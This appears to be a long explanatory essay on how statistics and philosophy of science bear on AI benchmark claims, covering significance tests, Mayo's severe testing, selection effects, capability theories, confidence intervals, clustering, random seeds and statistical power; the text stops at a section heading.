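# When benchmark results can support claims about what AI systems can do

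## What a significance test says about a benchmark score, and what makes a test severe

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that benchmarking has become the main way of evaluating AI. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and readers tend to treat them as evidence for broader capability claims, such as that the model can do university mathematics or repair software without supervision. A capability claim covers more than the items the model was tested on, so it can be false even when the score is correct.

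Statistics can provide part of the support for moving from a benchmark score to a claim about what an AI system can do. A researcher can use a significance test to estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a score as high as the one observed. The calculation assumes that nobody picked the score because it was high, but people evaluating AI systems often pick the best score from several model versions, prompts or benchmarks.

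### Score, null hypothesis and p-value

Suppose a model solves 395 of the 500 mathematics problems in a benchmark, or 79%. It would probably have solved a slightly different number if the benchmark's makers had chosen 500 other problems of the same kind. Most readers want to know the model's true rate, the share it would solve across the whole population of such problems. The score estimates that rate, and the standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate because of which problems happened to be chosen. For a true rate p and n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.75 and n = 500, it is 0.0194, or about 1.9 percentage points.

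A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that an effect is absent. Suppose an older model has a known true rate of 75%, and the developer wants to show that the new one is better. The null hypothesis is that the new model's true rate is no higher than 75%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. Here the new model's score is 2.07 standard errors above 75%, and a model with a true rate of exactly 75% would score at least that high about 2% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

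The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, explains the idea with a story about R. A. Fisher, the founder of modern significance tests. In the 1920s Muriel Bristol-Roach refused a cup of tea from Fisher because the milk had gone in first, and Fisher set out to test whether she could taste the difference. Suppose she had judged 16 cups and got 9 right. Someone who merely guessed would do at least that well 40% of the time, so the p-value is 0.4 and there is little sign of a special ability. (In the event she got every cup right.)

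The probability that a null hypothesis is true can differ greatly from the p-value, though people often read a p-value of 0.02 as a 2% chance that the null is true. A formula in Machete (2026), *Statistical Significance Revisited*, shows why. Suppose 90% of the changes developers try on a model make no difference, and their tests detect 80% of the changes that do. At a threshold of 0.05, those tests wrongly flag 4.5% of all changes and rightly flag 8%. More than a third of the "significant" improvements are then false, even though each test has a false-positive rate of only 5%. As Machete stresses, nobody knows in practice what share of null hypotheses are true, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a correction.

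### Weak and strong severity

A small p-value counts against the null hypothesis, but it does not settle which of the many alternatives the data support. If the true rate is above 75%, for example, it could be 76% or 90%. Mayo addresses this problem with the severity principle, which has a weaker and a stronger version.

Under the weak form, which is a minimum requirement, data that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the method was practically certain to find such agreement and had little or no capacity to find flaws in the claim. Mayo calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". Her example comes from cancer research at Duke University, and the problem will be familiar to people who work with benchmarks. Researchers built a model to predict which chemotherapy would suit which tumour, and between 2007 and 2010 more than 100 patients signed up for trials that relied on it. The proper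 way to check such a model is to hold back some of the data and see how well the model predicts them. A student later disclosed that the team had kept only the samples that fitted the model best and had thrown out more than half. When Baggerly and Coombes, two statisticians at another centre, applied the same methods but kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

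Under the strong form, there is evidence for a claim to the extent that it survives a test that was highly capable of finding flaws in it and found few or none. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, splits this into two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. Almost any published benchmark result meets the first condition, and arguments about whether to believe the result nearly always concern the second.

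Karl Popper coined the term "severe test" and called a claim "corroborated" when it had passed one. Mayo thinks he never defined severity adequately, and he denied that anyone could formalise it completely. Mayo measures severity with the error probabilities of statistical tests. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) points out that hers is only one of several conceptions of severity and that it differs from Popper's.

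The other ancestor is C. S. Peirce, who in the late nineteenth century criticised a formula proposed by a Dr Playfair. Playfair had noticed that the specific gravities of three forms of carbon were all roots of carbon's atomic weight, 12, and had extended the pattern to other elements. But in half of the cases he had adjusted the formula after looking at the numbers. Peirce paired the specific gravities of some elements with the atomic weights of others, so that any agreement had to be accidental, and found about as many agreements as Playfair had. The formula could still have been true, but Playfair's method would have produced the same support for it if it were false.

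### Working out the severity of a claim

For the claim that a model's true rate is above r, severity is the probability that the model would have scored lower than it did if its true rate were exactly r. If the true rate were below r, a lower score would be even more likely, so r is the hardest case to rule out. In practice, one subtracts r from the score, divides by the standard error at r, and looks up the result in a table of the normal distribution.

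A score of 79% on 500 items is good evidence that a model's true rate exceeds 75%, but weak evidence that it exceeds 78%. For the 75% claim, (0.79 − 0.75)/0.0194 = 2.07, which gives a severity of about 0.98. A model with a true rate of 75% would almost certainly have scored lower than 79%. For the 78% claim, the standard error is 0.0185 and the quotient is 0.54, so severity drops to about 0.70. A model with a true rate of 78% would match or beat the observed score roughly three times in ten, which is too often for the score to rule out that rate. The claim that the true rate exceeds 80% has a severity of only 0.29.

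Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, show that the severity of such a claim equals one minus the p-value for the hypothesis that denies it. The severity calculation adds the habit of asking about a range of claims, not just the one null hypothesis. Mayo recommends that researchers report at least one claim that their data do not warrant, and suggests the claim that the true value exceeds the observed one, which always has a severity of about 0.5. A developer who says that a model "solves at least 79% of such problems" because it scored 79% is making that claim.

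The choice of comparison also matters. If the problems were multiple choice with four options, a score of 79% would rule out guessing, and it would be far more probable for a model with a true rate of 85% than for a guesser. That does not make the score evidence for 85%, because the two hypotheses leave out the rates in between. Mayo calls this mistake non-exhaustive contrastivism. People make it whenever they treat beating a weak baseline as proof of a high level of skill.

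The method also works for results that are not statistically significant. Suppose the model had scored 76%. The p-value against 75% would be about 0.30, which would not establish whether the model had improved. The claim that the true rate is at most 80% would have a severity of 0.99, since a model at 80% would very probably have scored more than 76%. The claim that it is at most 77% would have a severity of only 0.70.

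Cella and Martin object to this use of severity. An analyst who sees a non-significant result and then looks for claims it might support is running new tests, and Mayo's calculation doesn't adjust for them. Cella and Martin's measure is designed to control the error rate however the analyst chooses those claims. In this example, it gives support of about 0.97 for "at most 80%" and 0.40 for "at most 77%". Both approaches strongly support the first claim. They differ on the second, whose severity of 0.70 could easily make it look better supported than it is.

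### Nominal and actual error rates

All the figures so far hold only if nobody picked the result for its score. Suppose the developer had trained 20 versions of the model, each with a true rate of 75%, and published the best-scoring one. Each version has about a 2% chance of scoring 79% or more. If their scores vary independently, the chance that at least one scores that high is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. The severity of the claim that the published version beats 75% then falls from 0.98 to roughly 0.68, even though the reader sees the same 395 correct answers and the same p-value of 0.02.

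The nominal error rate is the rate a researcher computes as if there had been only one test. The actual error rate is the rate for the whole procedure, including the choice of what to report. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, describe an investigator who tests 20 independent sets of data and reports only the smallest p-value, which is about 0.05. If all 20 effects are illusory, the chance of finding at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, so the actual error rate is about 64%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when someone chooses which result to report after seeing the scores. Mayo (2025), in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, gives an example from machine learning, in which researchers report only the comparisons where algorithm A beat algorithm B and attach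 a small nominal p-value to the claim that A is better.

Many Bayesians deny that any of this bears on the evidence, because they hold that once the data are in, only the probability of those data under the rival hypotheses matters. Mayo and Cox reply that the concern applies to the particular case as well as to the long run. If a procedure usually produces an impressive result when there is no real effect, then one impressive result from it gives no assurance that the effect is real, though there may be other grounds for believing in it.

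An experimenter can use one body of data to test several distinct questions, and each p-value keeps its ordinary meaning as long as the experimenter reports every answer. A developer who chooses 20 benchmarks in advance and publishes all the results, good and bad, meets this condition. The p-values lose that meaning when the developer reports only the few benchmarks with the best results.

### When searching the data does no harm

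Some searches do not weaken the evidence even though the searcher reports only the hit. Mayo's usual example is a DNA database, where the police compare a criminal's sample with the people on file, one after another, until they find a match. Mayo and Cox argue that this search does not need the correction required for the investigator with 20 data sets, even though both searches continued until something turned up.

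The investigator with 20 data sets does not know whether there is any effect to find, and chance alone can produce an apparent one. The police already know that somebody left the sample, and they are looking for its source with a test that very rarely matches the wrong person. Since at most one person can be that source, every non-match removes a suspect and slightly strengthens the case against whoever does match. Nineteen failed tests do not strengthen the case for an effect in the twentieth data set.

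The argument depends heavily on the accuracy of the individual test, which Mayo and Cox stipulate. With a false-match rate of one in a million, a comparison against five million innocent people would produce about five matches, so a match alone would prove little. Any search should therefore be judged by how often it would have produced a hit if the claim were false.

A developer who samples a thousand attempts at a theorem and keeps the one that a reliable proof checker accepts has good evidence that the proof is correct, because the checker would reject a false proof no matter how many attempts were made. The same search is poor evidence that the model usually proves such theorems. A developer who tries a thousand prompts and publishes the highest benchmark score has no equivalent of the proof checker to rule out luck, which can raise a score on a fixed set of items.

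### From the score to the capability claim

Even a sound p-value supports a claim only about a score. Mayo recalls the studies that for years showed less heart disease among women on hormone replacement therapy. The finding replicated well, but the women who took the hormones were already healthier and better educated, and a large randomised trial later showed a raised risk of heart disease. Repeating a measurement does not remove a bias built into it, and a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers will get a high score every time. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a high score indicates wider ability only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts the benchmark is meant to test.

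A reader assessing a capability claim needs to check that it is specific enough that it could be false, and that the margin is large compared with the standard error. The reader also needs to know how many models, runs, prompts and benchmarks the developer chose from, and whether the model could have seen the test items beforehand. Finally, the reader needs to judge whether the items represent the ability that the claim names, which cannot be determined from a p-value.

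## State the claim and what would make it false

A developer whose model solved 395 of the 500 mathematics problems could use that score to support at least five claims. They range in strength from a claim about only those 500 problems to a claim about the model's performance at work.

| Claim | What would make it false | What a significance test could detect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's success rate on these 500 problems is about 79% | The run was lucky, or the grader marked wrong answers as right | A lucky run, if the developer repeats the benchmark |
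| It would solve about 79% of similar problems | These 500 happened to suit the model, or it had trained on them | Only luck in the choice of problems |
| It is better than the older model at such problems | The older model would do as well on other problems, or with an equally good prompt | Only a lead small enough to be chance |
| It can do university mathematics | It relied on memorised answers, or on shortcuts that fail elsewhere | Neither failure, from this score alone |
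| It will give engineers reliable answers at work | Engineers' problems are different, or they cannot tolerate so many errors | Neither failure, from this score alone |

A model that had memorised the answers would get a tiny p-value, because its high score isn't due to chance. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that a benchmark cannot support an ability claim if a system without the ability could pass it. He wants evaluators to work out what the ability requires before they build the benchmark, and then to check that the test would expose a system that passed in some easier way. For example, an evaluator who suspects memorisation could change the numbers in the problems and run the model again. A significance test is then useful, because memorisation would show up as a difference between the two scores.

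A stronger claim can be true when a weaker one is false. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man who has memorised which vases in a collection are Ming and which are forgeries. He cannot detect forgeries in general, but an auctioneer who only shows him those vases could safely employ him. Similarly, a model that has memorised its answers may serve users well if they only ask questions it has already seen.

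### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Developers usually support the first two claims with the same number, which makes the claims easy to confuse. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two quantities separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to them.

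The estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may both be 79%, but their errors differ. Suppose the model always solves 345 of the 500 problems, never solves 55, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 79%, and luck on those 100 problems typically moves its score on a single run by about 1 percentage point. Averaging ten runs cuts that error to about 0.3 points, and enough runs would remove it almost entirely. The standard error for generalized accuracy is larger, at 1.8 points after one run, because another 500 problems would contain a different mixture of easy and hard ones. Ten runs reduce it only to about 1.6 points, and the developer would need more problems to reduce it much further.

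This is also why two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The earlier p-value of 0.02 is based on a known rate of 75% for the older model, but a developer would normally have to measure that rate. Suppose the older model solves 375 of the same 500 problems, and both models give the same answers on every run. The new model solves 90 problems that the older one misses, and misses 70 that the older one solves. The new model is then certainly better on these 500 problems, by 20 problems.

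It is less certain that the new model is better on similar problems. If the models were equally good, each of the 160 problems that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. The new model would then solve at least 90 of the 160 about 7% of the time, so the difference in generalized accuracy is not significant at the 0.05 level.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, some pairs of models may differ in this way on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but overstates the error in benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also estimated generalized accuracy with mixed models, which gain precision by making more assumptions about the items. A buyer with a fixed list of 500 tasks needs only benchmark accuracy. Most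 other readers want generalized accuracy and should expect wider margins of error.

### From similar items to tasks and decisions

Generalized accuracy still covers only problems like those in the benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) draws on educational testing theory to describe what else a reader would have to assume to claim more. It separates five inferences, and the table shows each one for the 79% score.

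| Inference | Conclusion from the 79% score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would solve 79% of problems drawn from the same source | The test problems are independent of the model, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other mathematics benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
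| Conceptualization | It succeeds 79% of the time at university mathematics | The problems capture the essentials of the subject and cover its range, and the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | If 79% is the best score so far, no system could do better | Developers have tried diverse enough models with enough data, and the data include the relevant information |
| Decision | A firm should adopt the model | The rule for acting on the score reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful wider effects |

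A conclusion about a task usually relies on the conditions for generalization and extrapolation as well as its own. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so weaker ones are sometimes enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka add two more for claims about a language model's underlying abilities. Researchers need a theory that explains the ability and relates it to others, and the test must include the behaviour that the theory links to the ability. They think nobody yet has a well-tested theory of this kind for language models.

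Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to measure progress in image recognition. When researchers built a new test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image collections produced a similar pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is more reliable for ranking models at classifying images than for estimating how often they are wrong. A claim that one model is better than another can therefore be safer than a claim about a model's error rate.

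Rankings are not always so stable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, and all of them did poorly. When the organisers resampled the test data, a different model came first at predicting school grades more than half the time. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only the conclusion that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor. The results don't support the broader claim that nobody can predict life outcomes, because the data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features, and later interviews found influences that the survey had missed.

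### Theories of capability

The claim that a model "can do university mathematics" is hard to refute until somebody says what "can" means. In *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that evaluators who treat a score as evidence of a capability already assume a theory of capability, and should state that theory.

Most evaluators equate capability with a success rate over a population of tasks. They treat the observed score as the true score plus random error and weight every item equally. Psychologists developed an alternative for testing people, which treats ability as a latent trait, a hidden quantity that makes correct answers more or less likely. In a simple version, the probability of a correct answer is σ(aθ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how strongly success on the item depends on ability,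 and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. Two models that each solve 395 problems can then differ in ability if their errors fall on items with different values of a.

An evaluator can also assume that performance depends on several abilities. Some theories divide capability into separate skills, and allow for lucky guesses by models that lack a skill and mistakes by models that have it. The evaluator must then decide whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses simulations to compare a range of answers, from full compensation to a rule under which the weakest ability dominates.

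Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven open-source models on eight language tasks, with several wordings of each question. Average accuracy and the latent-trait method mostly ranked the models in the same order. But when one model had equal accuracy on two tasks, the latent-trait method estimated its ability as lower on the task with easier questions. Two skill-based theories also produced markedly different estimates of social reasoning, because one of them could attribute some errors to a lack of world knowledge. In this experiment, the choice of theory affected what a score meant more than which model came first.

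Some developers reply that benchmarks are engineering tools, and that a simple average is good enough for quick comparisons. Others care only whether scores predict results in real use. Jo and Wilson accept both uses, but point out that unstated assumptions become a problem when somebody cites the same scores as evidence of scientific progress. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. Evaluators also record whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory, because a developer could otherwise choose whichever theory makes the model look best.

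### Ability as success when the system tries

Philosophers have long debated a different account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* calls the conditional analysis. On this view, someone has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to AI by proposing that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds on the tasks it "tries".

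A model tries to add, in the sense used here, if addition is the best explanation of its output. This does not assume that the model has a will. One test is to change the input. The answer should change when the numbers change, and stay the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

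This account separates inability from refusal. A model trained to decline harmful requests may still be able to carry them out, and an unusual prompt may reveal that. The account has trouble with a model trained so thoroughly that it would never try. Intuitively, such a model has lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) finds that newer theories, which treat abilities as dispositions, have some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

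Harding and Sharadin discard outputs that were not real attempts, which also creates a statistical risk because an evaluator could use this step to remove embarrassing failures. They therefore ask evaluators to decide in advance what counts as a real attempt, and to be cautious when a model attempts only a narrow range of tasks.

### One success in fifty attempts

Suppose a model makes fifty attempts to prove a theorem, and a reliable proof checker accepts one of them. If capability is a success rate, the model's estimated rate is 2%, and whether it "can" prove the theorem depends on a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the probability of success to exceed a chosen threshold, so that lucky guesses do not count. Most people would set it well above 2%. Harding and Sharadin note that the threshold should depend on the capability, since a single success may be a concern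 for a capability such as producing hate speech.

The claim also has to specify how many attempts the system gets. If the true success rate is 2% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one proof in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. So the model could usually fail to prove the theorem, while a system that runs it fifty times and checks every result usually succeeds.

Under the latent-trait account with a = 1, a model that proves a theorem 2% of the time has an ability about 3.9 units below the theorem's difficulty. The same model should prove a theorem 3.9 units easier about half the time, which an evaluator could check.

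Under the conditional analysis, the evaluator needs to know why the 49 failures happened. *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, reports that all 16 runs on one problem ended in timeout errors in the proof software, and it counts them as failures. That is fair if the claim is about the whole system's success rate, but those runs are little evidence of whether the model could have proved the theorem with working software. If the 49 failures were genuine attempts, however, the model was not reliable under those conditions, and the evaluator would have to find conditions under which it was reliable before crediting it with the ability.

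Philosophers disagree about what the one success proves. *Abilities and Success* describes two conflicting intuitions: that anyone who has done something was able to do it, and that ability requires control. A poor darts player may hit the bullseye once without having the ability to hit it. A long proof is better evidence of ability than a bullseye, because a program producing random text would almost never write such a proof, even in fifty attempts. The success therefore practically rules out blind luck, but the model may have copied the proof and may rarely produce another.

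One success across fifty different theorems would be harder to interpret. The model might always prove one theorem and never the others, or it might have a 2% chance on each. Only repeated attempts at each theorem could distinguish these cases. NIST describes a milder example, in which models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems but were more consistent on individual questions in one set.

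*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 open mathematical problems, chosen in advance, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other models solved none. Because the paper reports every attempt, 3% is GPT-6 Astra's true success rate in that set-up. It may still understate the model's mathematical ability, since a model can find an argument but fail to write it in the checker's formal language.

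Another project used AI to screen 700 problems that a database listed as open, and classed 13 of them, just under 2%, as "addressed". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this percentage is not a rate of successful proof, because in eight of the 13 cases the solution was already in the literature, and nobody had separately confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

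## Compute the error when nothing has been selected

Once a developer has stated a claim, the next step is to work out how far chance could have moved the score. This is easiest when the developer fixed the model, the prompt and the items before seeing any results. Few researchers make this calculation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

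The Oxford Internet Institute, in *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), concluded that reported differences between systems could therefore be due to chance. Many probably were not, since a gap of 20 points on several thousand items is very unlikely to arise by chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their answers agreed only moderately. The 16% is a rough measure of what academics do, and gives little indication of how many of their results would pass a significance test.

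### The error in a single score

For the model that solved 395 of 500 problems, the standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The earlier figure of 1.9 used the 75% rate under test instead of the observed score. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 75.4% to 82.6%. If researchers repeated the test and the calculation many times with new problems, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

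A model that solves 15 of 30 problems scores 50%, with a standard error of 9.1 points and a 95% interval from 32% to 68%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) calculated the margins for 13 well-known benchmarks, using language models they had trained. The 95% margin was about 8 points either way on COPA, which has 100 items, and 0.7 points on MMLU, which has 14,042. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended that researchers report the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

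The interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The approximation becomes unreliable on small benchmarks, especially when scores are close to 0% or 100%. For a model that solves 28 of 30 problems, the formula gives an interval of 84% to 102%. For a model that solves all 30, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail.

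Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating benchmarks with known true rates. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often for smaller benchmarks. One alternative is the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate that the score does not rule out when the standard error is calculated at that rate. It runs from 79% to 98% for 28 correct answers out of 30, and from 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

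Another option is a Bayesian interval. The researcher starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what was plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, the interval for a perfect score on 30 items is almost the same as Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation favoured this method somewhat, because they drew the true rates from the same distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

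Bowyer and colleagues agree with defenders of the normal approximation that it is good enough when a benchmark is large. For 395 correct answers out of 500, the Wilson interval is 75.2% to 82.3%, almost the same as the normal interval. But no fixed number of items makes the approximation safe, and the alternatives take almost no computation, so there is little reason not to use them.

### Two models on the same items

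Suppose another model solves 379 of the same 500 problems, or 75.8%. A reader who has only the two totals must combine their standard errors, which gives √(1.82² + 1.92²), or 2.6 points, for the difference. The 3.2-point gap is 1.2 standard errors. Equally good models would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 23% of the time.

A reader who can see the results for each problem can compare the models more precisely. Suppose both models solve 357 problems and both miss 83. Those 440 problems do not show which model is better. Of the other 60, only the first model solves 38 and only the rival solves 22. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 would be like a coin toss, and the first model would be expected to solve 30, with a standard deviation of 3.9. Its 38 is 2.07 standard deviations above that, so the p-value is about 0.04.

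That p-value also uses the normal approximation. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 0.052, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The developer should therefore choose the test in advance, and readers should not give much weight to the difference between 0.04 and 0.052. Both are much stronger evidence than the 0.23 from the totals.

Pairing helps because hard problems tend to be hard for both models, so the variation due to difficulty largely cancels out. Miller gives the squared standard error of the difference as SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B, where r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. Here r is 0.66, and the standard error falls from 2.6 points to 1.5. The lead of 20 problems in the earlier example was larger but was weaker evidence, because those two models disagreed on 160 problems. Readers can make a paired comparison only if developers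 publish results for each item.

### Items that come in groups

All these formulas assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or include many versions of one problem. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results in the same group. The standard error stays about the same if those results are uncorrelated, but if a model always gets a whole group right or wrong, each group counts as a single item.

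The correction can be large. Miller computed it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 points to 1.34. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

A simpler formula from survey research multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school mathematics problem. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they all came from only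 ten templates. With ten problems per template and ρ at 0.74, the formula multiplies the variance by 7.7, so the 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider with ten templates than with 100, and they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Clustering matters less when tasks come from more varied groups. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of from the whole set, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0. Qiu calculates that those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. By the same reasoning, when a reader wants to know about new kinds of task, the sample is the set of task families rather than the individual tasks.

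Clustered methods need enough groups to estimate how much groups differ. In Qiu's experiments, resampling whole templates produced intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. On SWE-bench, the equivalent method's intervals never contained the true score when all 40 tasks came from one repository. Intervals widened using an estimate of ρ from other data did better. They contained the true score at least 93% of the time on both benchmarks when the score was a plain success rate, but less often when a model needed only one success in 16 attempts.

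Evaluators should adjust only for groups that would change if someone built the benchmark again. Qiu also grouped the problems in MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mixture of groups varied between samples. They contained it 99% of the time when every sample had the same mixture, and no adjustment was necessary.

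Miller combines pairing and clustering in an invented comparison of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a programming benchmark (standard error 2.1) and by 2.7 on MGSM (standard error 1.7), while Galleon leads by 2.5 on MATH, a set of 5,000 problems (standard error 0.7). Only Galleon's lead is significant, though counting wins would favor Dreadnought.

### Repeated runs and random seeds

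Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, (V + L/K)/n. V is the variance in the model's chance of success across items, L is the average variance from randomness in the answers to each item, n is the number of items and K is the number of answers per item.

If a model's chances of success on the items are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, V is 1/12 and L is 1/6. Two answers per item then reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. The researcher must average the answers to each item before computing the standard error. Treating ten answers to each of 500 problems as 5,000 independent results would make the standard error far too small.

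Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, to reduce luck, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the remaining error. At a temperature of zero, a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes 0%. In the example with evenly spread chances, this triples V, from 1/12 to 1/4.

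Better statistical models may reduce the need for repeated runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that a statistical model fitted to five trials per task closely matched results from 80 trials.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much chance affects scores on small mathematics benchmarks. They ran nine open models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 contest problems worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40 worth 2.5 points each. They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small.

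They then used ten seeds to re-test models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful answers. The starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Its three Open-RS versions, with reported gains of 10–15%, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Another version, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%. The best Open-RS model led the starting model by 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.9, and DeepScaleR led it by 8.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6. Random variation between runs could easily explain the first lead but not the second.

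These standard errors are for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, ten runs reduce the starting model's standard error only from about 8.3 points to 6.9. Two other versions improved on AIME'24 but showed no significant gain on the following year's contest. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where training fits the old problems too closely. But each contest has only 30 problems, so the difference could also be partly chance.

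Repeated seeds do not capture every source of variation. The same model's average on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Luck in training also matters when a developer claims that a training method is better, not just that one trained model is. Madaan and colleagues trained ten language models that were identical except for their random starting values. The standard deviation of the models' scores ranged from 0.2 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 items, to 2.2 on COPA.

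### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Miller calculates that an evaluator needs about 7.85 × (ω² + L_A/K_A + L_B/K_B)/δ² items for 80% power to detect a difference δ at the 0.05 level. ω² measures how much the gap between the two models' chances of success varies from item to item, L_A and L_B measure each model's luck, and K_A and K_B are the number of answers each model gives per item.

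If ω² is 1/9, detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 969 independent items. That figure assumes no luck in the answers, which is realistic only if the evaluator can read the model's probabilities directly. If L is 1/6 for both models and each gives one answer per item, the test needs nearly 3,900 items. With only 198 items, the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points if each model answers each item once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times.

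In the comparison of 395 and 379 correct answers, the models disagreed on 12% of the items. With that much disagreement, 500 items give 80% power only for gaps of about 4.3 points or more. If the true lead were 3.2 points, the result would be significant only slightly more than half the time. A non-significant result would therefore have been poor evidence that the models were equally good. An evaluator can do this calculation with older data before paying for any runs.

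### Separating item difficulty from model performance

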